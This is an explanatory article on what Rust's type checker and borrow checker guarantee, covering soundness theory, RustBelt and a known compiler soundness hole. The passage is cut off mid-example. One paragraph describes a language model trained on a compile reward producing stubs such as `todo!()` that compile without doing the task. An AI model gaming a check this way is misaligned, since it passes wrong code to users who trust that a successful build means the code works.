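# Code that compiles and code that is correct: what type checkers and borrow checkers guarantee, and what is left to tests

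## What compiling checks and what correctness means

A compiler translates source code, the text that a programmer writes, into machine instructions that a computer can run. It also checks the code, and if a check fails, it reports an error and produces no program. Code that passes these checks compiles. A program that compiles is correct only if it also does what it is supposed to do on every input it may receive. Compilers for different languages check very different amounts. The compiler for Rust, a language for operating systems, browsers and other software close to the hardware, checks more than most, so Rust is a good language for studying how much successful compilation guarantees.

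The function `max` takes two numbers and returns the larger. In Rust, its first line, called the signature, is `fn max(a: i32, b: i32) -> i32`. The inputs `a` and `b` and the output all have the type `i32`, a whole number stored in 32 bits. The code in braces after the signature is the body.

### The stages of a build

According to the Rust Project's *Overview of the compiler*, a build begins with lexing, which cuts the text into tokens such as names, numbers and brackets, and parsing, which arranges the tokens into a tree. A missing closing brace in `max` stops the build here. In the same phase, the compiler expands macros (shorthands for longer code, written with an exclamation mark) and resolves names by connecting each one to a definition. If the body of `max` returns `c`, the build fails at this point because `c` has no definition.

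Next, the type checker works out what kind of value each expression yields and rejects operations on values of the wrong kind. A function body that returns the text `"seven"` fails because the signature gives the return type as `i32`. The compiler then checks that code branching on the possible forms of a value has a branch for each form.

The compiler then does borrow checking, which the Rust Project gives as its example of something other compilers don't do. Every value in Rust has one owner, the variable responsible for releasing its memory. A move gives the value a new owner and makes the old variable unusable. A reference gives access to a value without owning it, and a lifetime is the part of the program where a reference stays valid. The borrow checker rejects code that uses a value after moving it, or that keeps a reference to a value that no longer exists. It accepts `max` because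 Rust copies small values such as integers instead of moving them.

The remaining steps are code generation and linking. A generic function can serve many types, and during code generation the compiler makes a separate copy for each type the program uses it with. The compiler passes the result to LLVM, a code generator that compilers for several languages share. The linker then joins the pieces and any outside libraries into one file, and fails if the program calls an outside function that no library supplies.

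People who say their Rust code compiles may not have run these last stages. Cargo, Rust's build tool, has a command called `cargo check` that skips them to finish faster. Under the Rust Project's *cargo-check-lang-policy* (2023), `cargo build` catches every compilation error, while `cargo check` catches only some. A few errors in generic code appear only once the compiler has made copies of the code for particular types, and linking errors appear only during linking. The Rust Project considers both kinds of error rare in ordinary Rust code, so the difference is small, but a study that counts programs as compiling after `cargo check` uses a slightly weaker standard.

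Warnings don't stop a build. They come from lints, small checks for code that is legal but suspicious. If a programmer creates a variable and never uses it, the compiler prints a warning because, as the Rust Project's *Lints* puts it, that is "not wrong, so it's not an error". Some warnings point to probable mistakes in the logic. One example in the Rust Project's *Warn-by-default Lints* prints "small" for numbers from 0 up to but not including 100, "large" from 101 up to but not including 1000, and "larger" for everything else. The number 100 is in neither range, so the program prints "larger" for it. The compiler warns about the gap between the ranges but still builds the program.

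Other lints stop the build by default. The Rust Project's *Deny-by-default Lints* includes one for arithmetic that the compiler can tell in advance will overflow, meaning that the result won't fit in the space for it. Settings also partly determine whether a lint produces a warning or an error. The Rust Project's *Lint Levels* describes levels from "allow", which does nothing, to "forbid", which produces an error, and a programmer can raise or lower the level of most lints. Cargo silences lints in the outside libraries that a program depends on. The same source code can therefore compile under one configuration and fail under another, though no setting switches off the type checker or the borrow checker.

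### Five bodies for one signature

Here are five versions of `max`. Each of them, on its own, gets a compile pass.

```rust
fn max(a: i32, b: i32) -> i32 { a }
fn max(a: i32, b: i32) -> i32 { b }
fn max(a: i32, b: i32) -> i32 { todo!() }
fn max(a: i32, b: i32) -> i32 { loop {} }
fn max(a: i32, b: i32) -> i32 { if a > b { a } else { b } }
```

The first two return an `i32`, as declared, but it is the wrong one about half the time. The compiler warns that one input is unused, but the programmer can silence the warning by putting an underscore in front of the input's name.

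The body `todo!()` is a stub, a placeholder that satisfies the compiler without doing the task. The Rust Project's *Macro todo* recommends it to people who want to "let your code pass type analysis" while they work on something else. When the program reaches the stub, it panics, which is Rust's controlled stop at run time. A program also panics when a run-time check fails, for instance when code asks for the tenth item of a list of nine. An empty body would not have compiled. In *The todo! macro*, a chapter of an introductory book on Rust, the compiler rejects a function with empty braces for mismatched types, then accepts it once `todo!()` is added between them.

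A Rust function declared to return a number can compile even if its body never produces one. The Rust Project's *Divergence* defines a diverging expression as one that never completes normal execution, such as a panic or an endless loop. Rust gives both the special type `!`, which it can convert to any other type. In the forum thread *The Never Type and Unreachable Code Warnings*, one user offers `loop {}` as the body of a function declared to return a 64-bit integer, and another replies that if a function never returns, its return type could be anything. The Rust Project explains that the conversion is type-safe because the code that would receive the value never runs. A body that panics or loops forever therefore satisfies its signature, which guarantees only that any value the function returns will have the declared type.

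Clippy, a separate linting tool for Rust, can catch both. In a software vendor's copy of Clippy's documentation, Klocwork's *RS.CLIPPY.TODO* describes a lint against `todo!` in production code, and Klocwork's *RS.CLIPPY.INFINITE_LOOP* describes one for endless loops that may be unintended. Each lint looks for a recognisable pattern in the source code, so neither would catch a stub that returns 0.

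### Specifications and oracles

A specification distinguishes the fifth body from the rest. It is a statement, formal or informal, of what a program is supposed to do. For `max`, it could require the result to be at least `a`, at least `b`, and equal to one of them. Without the last requirement, a body that always returns the largest possible `i32` would satisfy the specification. A program is functionally correct if its behavior matches its specification on every input the specification covers.

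The compiler has the code and its types, but no statement of what the code is for. A human reader can infer a function's purpose from the name `max`, but the compiler treats the name only as a label and would accept the same code under the name `min`. There are $2^{64}$ possible pairs of inputs and $2^{32}$ possible answers to each, so $(2^{32})^{2^{64}}$ different functions fit the signature and always return, and exactly one of them computes the maximum. More elaborate types can express part of a specification, but somebody has to write that part first.

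In software testing, an oracle is whatever decides whether an output is right, such as the expected value in a test, a reference program, a proof checker or a person. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues compare a real oracle $D$ with an imaginary one, the ground truth $G$, which always gives the right answer. They call $D$ sound if $D(a)$ implies $G(a)$, meaning that everything it accepts is right, and complete if $G(a)$ implies $D(a)$, meaning that it accepts everything that is right. An oracle can go wrong in two ways, which Cem Kaner, a teacher of software testing, calls the miss and the false alarm in *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*. A miss is a false acceptance, in which a check lets a wrong program through.

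The oracles that Barr and colleagues define check what a program does when it runs, whereas a compiler checks its text. But people do use a successful compile as if it were an oracle for correctness, and used that way on the five bodies, it accepts one correct body and four incorrect ones. Barr and colleagues also describe implicit oracles, which need no specification because they detect only obvious faults such as crashes. An implicit oracle would catch the `todo!()` body on the first call but would never catch the body that returns `a`.

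A test with an expected value catches more wrong bodies, but not all of them. A test that calls `max(3, 7)` and expects 7 catches the first body but not the second. Adding a test that calls `max(7, 3)` and expects 7 catches the second as well. But a sixth body that always returns 7 passes both tests.

### Rice's theorem

Even if the compiler had the specification, it could not in general check whether an arbitrary program meets it. This follows from a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. The theorem applies to any property of what programs do when they run, as opposed to how their text reads, that some programs have and others don't. No program can correctly decide, for every program it receives, whether that program has the property.

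The argument is short enough to give for `max`. Imagine a tool that always answers, correctly, whether a function computes the maximum. Take any program P and any input to it, and write a new function that first runs P on that input, throws the result away, and then returns the larger of `a` and `b`. If P finishes, the new function computes the maximum. If P runs forever, the new function never returns anything. So the tool's verdict on the new function would reveal whether P finishes, and that question, the halting problem, is one that no program can answer in general. (The theorem concerns idealised machines with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of states, but far too many for anyone to run through.)

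It follows that no checker for such a property can always halt while accepting every good program and rejecting every bad one. Type checkers usually reject some good programs, because they apply rules to the text that are stricter than necessary. For example, the Rust expression `if true { 1 } else { "one" }` can only yield the number 1, but the type checker rejects it because its two branches have different types. A test suite instead lets some bad programs through.

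The Rust compiler faces the same limit when it runs code itself. It computes some constants during the build, and a constant defined by an endless loop would hang it. The compiler has no general way to prove that a loop is endless, so it reports an error once the computation has run for a long time, according to the Rust Project. A constant that is merely slow to compute triggers the same error, which the programmer can switch off.

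Programs can still be proved correct. Rice's theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but if a programmer supplies a proof or suitable annotations with the code, the tool only has to check them, which is much easier.

### Safety and liveness

Specifications contain two kinds of requirements. A safety property requires that nothing bad happens, and a liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. If a run violates a safety property, it does so at an identifiable moment, and nothing the program does later can repair the violation. No finite part of a run can violate a liveness property, because the good thing might still happen later.

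For `max`, the safety property is that it never returns anything but the larger number, and the liveness property is that it returns. The bodies `a` and `b` satisfy only liveness, because they return but can give the wrong number. The stub and the endless loop satisfy only safety, because they never return. A tester waiting for the loop to finish can never be sure that it won't. In practice, testers set a time limit. "Returns within one second" is a safety property, because a run that violates it does so at a definite moment.

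Type checkers and borrow checkers mostly prove safety properties. A soundness theorem for a type system guarantees that accepted programs never perform certain forbidden operations. A program can easily satisfy this guarantee by stopping early or doing nothing useful.

In Rust, the type `Option` represents a value that may be absent, and `Result` represents either a successful outcome or an error. The compiler won't let a programmer treat either one as a plain value, so the code has to deal with the missing value or error somehow. One way is to call `unwrap`, which returns the value if there is one and panics if there isn't, so a program that compiles may still stop while running. The keyword `unsafe` marks code that may perform operations whose safety the programmer, rather than the compiler, must ensure. Rust code without it is called safe Rust.

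False acceptances, in which a wrong program compiles, matter in both training and reviewing AI-written code. Developers can train a language model to write programs with a compile reward, a score it earns when its code compiles. Under that reward alone, the `todo!()` body earns as much as the real comparison, and a false acceptance reinforces whatever habit produced the wrong program. A person or program that receives code from an AI agent can also take a successful build as a reason to accept it, in which case a false acceptance puts one wrong program into use.

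## Theory: what type checking and Rust's ownership rules prove

A type checker can be sound in the same sense as an oracle, meaning that every program it accepts has the property the checker is meant to verify. The language's designers choose this property, which is much narrower than correctness.

### What "going wrong" means

The classic slogan is that well-typed programs cannot go wrong. Milner gave "go wrong" a technical meaning in *A Theory of Type Polymorphism in Programming* (1978). He defined a small language with a special value, `wrong`, for failures at run time. A program produces `wrong` only when the condition of a conditional is neither true nor false, or when the program tries to call something that isn't a function, such as the number 3.

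The notation $[\![e]\!]$ means the value that an expression $e$ evaluates to, and $v : \tau$ means that the value $v$ has type $\tau$. Milner proved that if the typing rules give $e$ the type $\tau$, and the variables in $e$ hold values of their declared types, then $[\![e]\!] : \tau$. His definitions give `wrong` no type, so $[\![e]\!] \neq$ `wrong`.

A computation that never finishes also needs a value in this scheme. Milner used $\bot$, pronounced "bottom", which is the only value in his system that has every type. The theorem therefore also holds when the body of `max` is `loop {}`, whatever signature `max` has.

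The converse of the theorem is false, because Milner's checker also rejected some useful programs that could not go wrong. One example is a function that applies another function `f` to two lists of different types. This is safe if `f` reverses lists, but his rules allow `f` only one type inside the body. By then his checker had been in use for nearly two years as part of the language ML, and he described it as a filter that "traps a significant proportion of programming errors".

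### Progress and preservation

Milner's method needs a mathematical value for every expression. *A Logical Approach to Type Soundness* (Timany, Krebbers and colleagues, 2024) reports that this was hard to extend to languages with concurrency or with complicated data that changes as the program runs. *A Syntactic Approach to Type Soundness* (Wright and Felleisen, 1994) instead treats running a program as rewriting its text, where each step replaces a part of the program with something simpler, according to fixed rules. A program is stuck if it hasn't finished and no rule applies. *Well-typed programs can't be blamed* recounts that the slogan about well-typed programs changed accordingly, from "can't go wrong" to "don't get stuck".

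Textbooks now split the proof into two lemmas. The notation $\vdash e : \tau$ means that the typing rules give $e$ the type $\tau$, and $e \to e'$ means that $e$ becomes $e'$ in one step.

- Preservation: if $\vdash e : \tau$ and $e \to e'$, then $\vdash e' : \tau$.
- Progress: if $\vdash e : \tau$, then either $e$ is a finished value or there is some $e'$ with $e \to e'$.

Wright and Felleisen adapted preservation from an older theorem in logic. They handled the other half of the soundness proof by analyzing "faulty" expressions. According to Timany and colleagues, Robert Harper replaced that analysis with the simpler progress lemma.

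Here is `1 + max(3, 7)` with the call replaced by the correct body of `max`. It evaluates in three steps, and the right-hand column gives the type of the whole expression at each stage.

```
1 + (if 3 > 7 { 3 } else { 7 })      i32
1 + (if false { 3 } else { 7 })      i32
1 + 7                                i32
8                                    i32
```

Under the typing rules, a whole number has type `i32`, and a sum has type `i32` if both sides do. A comparison of two numbers has type `bool`, whose only values are `true` and `false`. A conditional has type $\tau$ if its condition has type `bool` and both branches have type $\tau$.

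In the first line, progress holds because `>` has a number on each side, and the language has a rule for comparing numbers. The step replaces `3 > 7` with `false`. Both have type `bool`, so the conditional still obeys its typing rule, and preservation holds. In the second line, the condition is a finished `bool`, so it must be `true` or `false`, and the language has a rule for each. The step discards one branch, but both branches have type `i32`, so the sum is still well typed. The third line adds two numbers, and the fourth is a finished value.

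A well-typed program either has finished or can take a step, and the result of that step is also well typed. The same argument applies after every step, so a well-typed program never gets stuck, however long it runs.

The expression `1 + (if 3 > 7 { 3 } else { "seven" })` becomes `1 + "seven"` after two evaluation steps, and the language has no rule for adding a number to text. The type checker rejects the expression before it runs because the two branches of the `if` have different types.

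### What soundness leaves out

With the wrong body of `max`, which always returns `a`, the expression becomes `1 + 3` and then `4`. Every stage has type `i32` and the program never gets stuck, so both lemmas still hold. They would hold for any wrong answer of the right type. An endless loop also satisfies them, because it always has a next step.

The progress theorem needs a small change to account for run-time errors. `10 / 0` has the same type as `10 / 2` but no sensible answer. A language designer can add a rule under which `10 / 0` steps to an error that stops the program. Progress then means that a well-typed expression is a value, can take another step, or is a declared error. In Rust the declared error is a panic, which `todo!()` also causes.

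What soundness excludes therefore depends on which operations the language defines. In C, reading the tenth item of a nine-item array is undefined behaviour, so the standard places no limits on what the program does. It may read whatever lies next in memory, crash, or appear to work. Rust defines the same mistake as a panic, and its compiler adds a check before the access wherever it can't show that the index is in range. Types alone can't rule out the mistake, because `v[i]` has the same type for every `i`. So part of Rust's safety comes from run-time checks, and a program that panics when one fails still behaves as the soundness theorem requires.

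Some languages give up soundness on purpose. TypeScript adds types to JavaScript, the language of web pages, and its designers put a provably sound type system on their published list of things they were not trying to build. They preferred to balance correctness against productivity. The best-known gap is the type `any`. TypeScript lets a programmer use a value of type `any` as a number, a function or anything else without a check. At least `any` is visible in the code. Other gaps aren't:

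```typescript
const nums: number[] = [1];
const mixed: (number | string)[] = nums;
mixed.push("two");
nums[1].toFixed();
```

The second line gives the same array a second name, with a looser type that allows text as well as numbers. The third line adds text under that name. TypeScript accepts all four lines, but the fourth treats the text as a number and fails at run time. This violates the preservation lemma, because an expression of type `number` has produced a string. Memory isn't at risk, since JavaScript tracks the kind of every value while it runs and throws an error here.

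Java allows the equivalent of the second line but checks each later write to the array and throws a declared exception if the new item has the wrong type, so the theorem still holds.

### Ownership, moves and references

While the theorems so far concern the kinds of values, Rust's ownership rules concern memory. In C and C++, a program can release a block of memory and then use it again (a use after free) or release it twice (a double free), and both are undefined behaviour. *RustBelt* (Jung, Jourdan and colleagues, 2018) traces these errors, along with data races between threads, to the combination of aliasing, where a program can reach the same piece of memory in more than one way, and mutation, where it changes what is stored there. Either is harmless alone, and Rust's rules stop them from happening together.

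When a value's one owner goes out of scope, that is, when execution leaves the block of code that declares it, the compiler inserts a call that releases the value's memory. Assigning the value to another variable, or passing it to a function, moves it:

```rust
let v = vec![1, 2, 3];
let w = v;
println!("{:?}", v);    // rejected: v has moved
```

A `Vec`, or vector, is a list that can grow. The items are in a block of memory, and the variable holds the block's address, its size and the length of the list. The move copies these three values but not the items, so `v` and `w` would both point to the same block. If both remained usable, each would release the block when it went out of scope. The compiler prevents this by treating `v` as no longer holding a value after the move, so the last line doesn't compile and only `w` releases the block.

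Moving a value into every function that needs it and back out again would be tedious, so Rust also lets a program lend the value through a reference, which is called borrowing. A shared reference, `&v`, allows reading, and a mutable reference, `&mut v`, allows writing as well. At any moment a value may have any number of shared references or exactly one mutable reference, but not both. This rule prevents a value from being mutated through one reference while it is aliased by another.

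A reference also may not outlive the value it points to:

```rust
let r;
{
    let x = 5;
    r = &x;
}                       // x ends here
println!("{}", r);      // so the compiler rejects this use of r
```

The lifetime of `r` must extend to the last line, but `x` goes out of scope at the closing brace, so the build fails. Programmers rarely write lifetimes out. When they do, they use names such as `'a`, so `&'a i32` means a reference to an `i32` that stays valid for the lifetime `'a`.

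### Pushing to a vector while holding a reference into it

The rules explain how Rust rejects a mistake that is easy to make in C++:

```cpp
std::vector<int> v = {1, 2, 3};
int& first = v[0];
v.push_back(4);
std::cout << first;
```

A C++ compiler accepts this code. The vector typically starts with a block that has room for three numbers. To add a fourth, `push_back` allocates a larger block, copies the numbers into it and frees the old one. But `first` still holds an address in the old block, so the last line reads freed memory. The program may print 1, print an unrelated number, or crash. It would have worked if the vector had had spare room, which is why testing can miss the bug.

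The Rust version doesn't compile:

```rust
let mut v = vec![1, 2, 3];
let first = &v[0];
v.push(4);              // rejected
println!("{}", first);
```

The borrow checker has no rule about vectors or about moving blocks of memory. It derives the rejection from the signatures of two functions. Leaving out some notation, they are:

```rust
fn index<'b>(v: &'b Vec<i32>, i: usize) -> &'b i32
fn push<'c>(v: &'c mut Vec<i32>, item: i32)
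```

The expression `&v[0]` calls `index`, whose signature gives the input and output references the same lifetime `'b`, so `v` stays borrowed for as long as the result is in use. The last line uses `first`, so `'b` has to run from the second line to the fourth. The call to `push` on the third line needs a mutable reference to `v`, which has to be the only reference to `v` at that moment. But `'b` includes the third line, so a shared reference exists there too, and the two borrows conflict.

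If the third and fourth lines are swapped, the program compiles, because nothing uses `first` after the `push`. Jung and colleagues describe an older, stricter version of the check, in which the borrow lasted until `first` went out of scope. Since late 2018 the compiler has ended the borrow at the last use of `first`.

The borrow checker uses only the signatures of the functions being called, not their bodies. This makes the check fast, and a change inside `push` can't stop code elsewhere from compiling unless the signature changes too. But it also rejects harmless programs. If the programmer reserves room for ten numbers, `push` won't move anything, but the compiler still reports an error because the signature of `push` doesn't show whether there is spare room. A common fix is to copy the number with `let first = v[0];`. This removes the memory error but leaves open whether the program should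 have used the old value or the current one.

### Send and Sync

A data race happens when two threads, parts of a program that run at the same time, access the same memory without coordinating and at least one of them writes. Data races are undefined behaviour in Rust, as in C++. They require both aliasing and mutation, so the ownership rules already prevent most of them. If one thread sends a vector to another, ownership moves to the receiver and the sender can no longer use the vector. Two threads may hold shared references to one vector and print it simultaneously, because neither can change it. Once both have finished, the original owner can add to it again.

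The difficulty is that some Rust types allow changes through a shared reference. The simplest is `Cell`, a container with one function that reads a copy of its contents and another that replaces them. Within a single thread this is safe, because `Cell` never hands out a reference to what it contains, so a replacement can't leave anyone with an invalid reference. Between threads it isn't:

```rust
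let c = Cell::new(0);
join(|| c.set(1), || println!("{}", c.get()));
```

The `join` function, from a library for parallel programs, runs two pieces of code in separate threads. Here, one thread would write to `c` while the other reads it.

Rust uses two traits to reject this program. A trait is a named ability that a type can have and that a function can require of its inputs. A type is `Send` if a program can safely pass its values to another thread, and `Sync` if several threads can safely hold shared references to one value. `T` is `Sync` exactly when `&T` is `Send`. `Cell` is not `Sync`, because replacing its contents involves no coordination between threads, so `&Cell` is not `Send`. The code passed to `join` captures a `&Cell`, so it isn't `Send` either, but `join` requires `Send`. The compiler finds this error through ordinary type checking, without analyzing which thread runs when.

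The compiler works out both traits for most types. A structure is `Send` if all its parts are. `Rc`, a pointer that counts its owners and releases the memory when the count reaches zero, is not `Send`, because two threads could update the count at the same time, lose an update and release the memory too early. `Arc` does the same job with slower, coordinated updates, and it can cross between threads. `Mutex` makes a value safe to share by putting a lock on it. A thread that takes the lock receives a guard, through which it accesses the contents, and the lock opens when the guard goes out of scope. Lifetimes ensure that no reference to the contents outlasts the guard.

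Without data races, threads can still wait for each other forever, or do their work in the wrong order.

### What RustBelt proved

Progress and preservation apply only to programs that pass the type checker in full, and hardly any Rust program does. `Vec` contains unsafe code because managing a block of memory takes raw pointers, which are addresses that the borrow checker doesn't track. `Cell`, `Rc`, `Arc` and `Mutex` contain unsafe code too. Other safe languages also let programs bypass their rules, and Timany and colleagues observe that the standard theorem doesn't cover programs that do.

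Libraries that are safe separately may also be unsafe together. Rust programmers discovered this in 2015, in what they call the Leakpocalypse. One library function started a thread that could hold references to the caller's local variables. It returned a guard that, when destroyed, waited for the thread to finish, so that the variables would outlast the thread. But `Rc` allows a program to build a ring of values that keep each other alive and are never destroyed. A guard inside such a ring never waits, so the thread can go on using variables that no longer exist.

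Jung and colleagues therefore went back to Milner's idea of giving each type a meaning. They designed λRust, a simplified language close to the form the Rust compiler translates programs into before borrow checking. For each type they wrote two logical conditions, one for owning a value of that type and one for holding a shared reference to it. Code has a type in this sense if it behaves as the conditions require, so unsafe code can have a type that the type checker could never have derived. A type is `Send` in this model if its ownership condition doesn't depend on which thread the owner is in.

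They then proved two theorems. The fundamental theorem shows that every typing rule of λRust holds as a claim about behaviour, so any code the type checker accepts behaves as its type requires. The adequacy theorem shows that a complete program that behaves as its type requires never gets stuck. An invalid memory access or a data race can leave a λRust program stuck, so the two theorems together rule out both.

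Each library that contains unsafe code still needs a proof that its functions behave as their declared types require. For `Mutex`, the proof shows that either the mutex is locked and the thread that locked it has the contents, or it is unlocked and the mutex has them, and that this is always the case. A λRust program is safe to run if the only code in it that fails the type checker is in libraries with such a proof. Because every proof uses the same meanings for the types, these libraries are also safe to use together.

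Jung and colleagues wrote the proofs in Coq, a program that checks each step of a mathematical argument. They met the obligation for λRust versions of `Cell`, `RefCell`, `Rc`, `Arc`, `Mutex`, `RwLock` and several functions, including those that start threads. In the process, they found a soundness bug in Rust's standard library. The guard of a `Mutex` was `Sync` even when the contents were a `Cell`, so two threads could share one guard and change the `Cell` at the same time.

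λRust is a realistic subset of Rust, but it omits a good deal. It has no traits apart from the treatment of `Send`, `Sync` and a few similar properties. It assumes that all threads see coordinated memory operations in one common order, while real processors and Rust's libraries use weaker and faster arrangements. It ignores the clean-up that runs after a panic. Its `Mutex` uses a simple lock of its own, where Rust's used the operating system's. And the proof concerns the rules of λRust, not the compiler that people run. So it is strong evidence that the design of the ownership rules is right, and weaker evidence about any particular build.

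### Rules for unsafe code

Authors of unsafe code need to know what they are allowed to do, and for pointers this is less obvious than it seems. Consider a function that takes two mutable references:

```rust
fn f(x: &mut i32, y: &mut i32) -> i32 {
    *x = 1;
    *y = 2;
    *x
}
```

In safe Rust, `x` and `y` can't refer to the same number, since each mutable reference has to be the only one. A compiler would like to use this fact. It could return 1 without reading `x` again, which makes the program faster. But unsafe code can call the function like this:

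```rust
let mut n = 0;
let p: *mut i32 = &mut n;
let r = unsafe { f(&mut *p, &mut *p) };
```

Here `p` is a raw pointer, and both references made from it point to `n`. The program compiles. It would set `r` to 2 if run line by line, but to 1 after the optimisation. The optimisation is legitimate only if the language defines this call as undefined behaviour, which requires an exact rule for which calls are undefined.

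Ralf Jung and others proposed such a rule, Stacked Borrows, after RustBelt. It models each memory location as having a stack of labels, one for each pointer currently allowed to use that location. Making a reference from an existing pointer adds a label on top of that pointer's label. Writing through a pointer, or making a new mutable reference from it, removes all the labels above its own. Using a pointer whose label is gone is undefined behaviour. In the example, the stack for `n` first holds `n` and `p`. The first `&mut *p` adds `x`. The second `&mut *p` is a use of `p`, so it removes `x` and then adds `y`. When `f` then uses `x`, the label for `x` is gone, so the program has broken the rule. Safe code never breaks the rule, because the borrow checker enforces a stricter version of it.

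Stacked Borrows forbids some things that existing unsafe code often does. Tree Borrows, which Neven Villani and others published in 2025, replaces the stack with a tree, so that several references made from one pointer can exist side by side for a time. It also treats a new mutable reference as reserved until the program first writes through it, whereas Stacked Borrows treats creating the reference as a write. As a result, Tree Borrows accepts more existing code, and it still makes the call to `f` undefined. Both proposals come with machine-checked proofs that certain optimisations are correct under their rules.

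The borrow checker enforces neither rule on raw pointers. Miri, an interpreter for Rust, can check both while a program runs. It tracks every block of memory, including which parts have been initialized and which pointers may use them. It stops with an error if the program reads past the end of a block, uses a block after freeing it, reads uninitialized memory, creates an invalid value such as a `bool` that is neither true nor false, has a data race, or breaks the pointer rule the user selected.

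Miri is a form of testing, so it can find violations only in the runs it carries out. It is also far slower than normal execution and can't check most code written in other languages. A clean report from Miri doesn't meet the obligation in RustBelt, which covers every possible use of a library. Miri also doesn't compare results with a specification, so it would report no error in the body of `max` that returns `a`.

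### The conditions of the guarantee

Safe Rust has no undefined behaviour provided that, among other things, all the unsafe code in the program and the libraries it uses is correct. If a library's unsafe code is wrong, a caller who writes only safe Rust can trigger undefined behaviour. Adding `#![forbid(unsafe_code)]` to a program or library makes the compiler reject unsafe blocks there, but not in its dependencies.

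Checking unsafe blocks also requires reading the safe code in the same module. `Vec` stores its length in a private field, and its unsafe code relies on that length being correct. A function inside the module could set the length to 1000 without using any unsafe code, and later reads would run past the end of the allocated memory. Code outside the module can't access the field because it is private. The safety argument therefore depends on privacy, which progress and preservation don't cover. Timany and colleagues stress that a language can satisfy both lemmas even if its mechanism for keeping data private is completely broken.

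The guarantee also depends on foreign code being correct. Rust programs often call functions written in C, for example to use the operating system. The programmer writes a Rust signature for the C function, and the compiler can't check it against the C code. If the signature gives the wrong type, or if the C function writes where it shouldn't, the guarantee fails for the whole program. Even safe Rust can break the guarantee through the operating system, because Linux presents a running program's memory as a file that safe Rust can open and write to.

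Finally, the compiler has to implement the ownership rules correctly, and its code generator has to translate the program faithfully.

### A soundness hole from 2015

The best-known failure of the last condition is issue 25860 in the list of bugs for rustc, the standard Rust compiler. Somebody reported it in May 2015, the month in which Rust 1.0 came out. With clearer names, the example goes like this:

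```rust
static UNIT: &'static &'static () = &&();

fn shorten<'a, 'b, T>(_: &'a &'b (), v: &'b T) -> &'a T { v }

fn extend<'s, T>(x: &'s T) -> &'static T {
    let f: fn(_, &'s T) -> &'static T = shorten;
    f(UNIT, x)
}
```

The lifetime `'static` lasts as long as the program runs, and `()` is an empty value. The function `extend` takes a reference with any lifetime `'s` and returns it with the lifetime `'static`. Safe Rust should not allow this, because a caller could let the original value go out of scope and keep reading it through the returned reference, which is a use after free.

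Each step towards this looks reasonable. The function `shorten` takes a reference `v` that lasts for `'b` and returns it as one that lasts for `'a`, which is fine if `'b` is at least as long as `'a`. The signature implies this condition through its first parameter, a reference lasting `'a` to another reference lasting `'b`, which can be valid only if the inner reference lasts at least as long as the outer one. The compiler assumes the condition when it checks the body of `shorten`, and relies on callers to supply a first argument that satisfies it.

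The problem starts when `extend` stores `shorten` in the variable `f`, with `'static` for `'a` and `'s` for `'b`. The first parameter of `f` should have the type `&'static &'s ()`, which is valid only if `'s` lasts for the whole program. But Rust accepts a longer-lived reference wherever a shorter-lived one will do, so it lets `f` have a first parameter of type `&'static &'static ()` instead. That type is always valid, and `UNIT` fits it. This removes the condition on `'s` from the type before the compiler has checked it.

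The joke library cve-rs, published in 2024, uses this hole to produce a use-after-free, a buffer overflow and a crash without any unsafe code.

The compiler now rejects the example above, and its test suite includes a version of it with the expected error "lifetime may not live long enough". But the fix covers only function pointers with particular lifetimes, as in `f`. The underlying problem remains when the pointer's type is itself generic over a lifetime, written `for<'x> fn(...)`.

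A complete repair depends on rewriting the trait solver, a large part of the compiler that works out whether a type has a trait and which function a call to that trait refers to. In March, Alden (2026) reported in *Rust's next-generation trait solver* that a replacement was nearly finished and was intended partly to fix some soundness bugs. Since version 1.84, the compiler had already been using it, but only to check that implementations of a trait don't conflict, according to the Rust Project's *Stabilize the next-generation trait solver*. In August, lcnr (2026) announced in *Enabling the next-generation trait solver on nightly* that it was becoming the default in nightly, the daily test version of the compiler, and that the developers planned to bring it to the stable version "in the next months". The remaining soundness repairs come after that.

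The Rust Project plans to address these bugs through *Project Zero*, which aims to fix every known soundness bug in the type system so that only unsafe code can cause undefined behaviour. The project lists implied bounds on nested references, the subject of issue 25860, among the bugs that have to wait for the new solver and further work on lifetimes. The step that would fix most bugs of this type is dated "Future", while most other steps are dated 2026. The work is slow partly because a simple fix would also reject a lot of valid code.

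The Rust Project also keeps a test for issue 112905, a hole related to issue 25860. The test program forbids unsafe code, yet it turns a short-lived reference into a `'static` one and still passes the compiler's checks. The program needs an experimental feature, so it doesn't compile on the stable version of Rust.

Programmers are unlikely to run into these bugs by chance. In the forum thread *Any way to prevent "fake statics" in my code?*, a programmer worried that his code resembled the exploits for issue 25860, and the reply was that hitting the bug by accident is "extremely unlikely". The Rust Project also believes that the known holes have rarely if ever affected software in use, though it expects somebody to attack one eventually if they stay open. For ordinary code, bugs in unsafe code are therefore a more realistic worry than bugs in the compiler. But if a programmer may be deliberately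 trying to get past the compiler's checks, the fact that the code compiles doesn't guarantee memory safety, even with unsafe code forbidden throughout.

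## Constructed examples: programs that compile and are wrong

Exploiting a soundness bug takes some ingenuity, but ordinary mistakes also get past the type checker and the borrow checker. The Rustonomicon, the Rust Project's handbook on unsafe code, lists things that count as "safe" in Rust because they cause no undefined behaviour. They include overflowing an integer, leaking memory, deadlocking and deleting the production database.

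Unless otherwise noted in a comment, the programs below are safe Rust and compile. They omit imports, and most omit the surrounding `main` function.

### Wrong values

A programmer can pass two arguments of the same type in the wrong order:

```rust
fn withdraw(balance: i32, amount: i32) -> i32 { balance - amount }

let left = withdraw(30, 100);    // meant withdraw(100, 30)
```

Swapping the arguments to `withdraw` gives −70 instead of 70. The compiler accepts either order because both arguments are `i32`. The function itself is correct, so a test of `withdraw` alone passes, and only a test that runs the calling code can catch the mistake. Giving balances and amounts different types would turn the swap into a compile error.

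Loops often start or stop one item away from where they should:

```rust
fn sum(v: &[i32]) -> i32 {
    let mut total = 0;
    for i in 1..v.len() { total += v[i]; }
    total
}
```

Rust counts items from 0, so this loop skips the first one, and `sum(&[10, 20, 30])` returns 50 instead of 60. A test finds the mistake only if the first item isn't 0. A mistake at the other end is easier to notice, because with the range `0..=v.len()` the loop goes one item too far and the bounds check panics on every call. Looping over the items directly, with `for x in v`, avoids both mistakes because it needs no explicit bounds.

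The next function converts a number to the type `u8`, which holds whole numbers from 0 to 255:

```rust
fn to_byte(n: i32) -> u8 { n as u8 }
```

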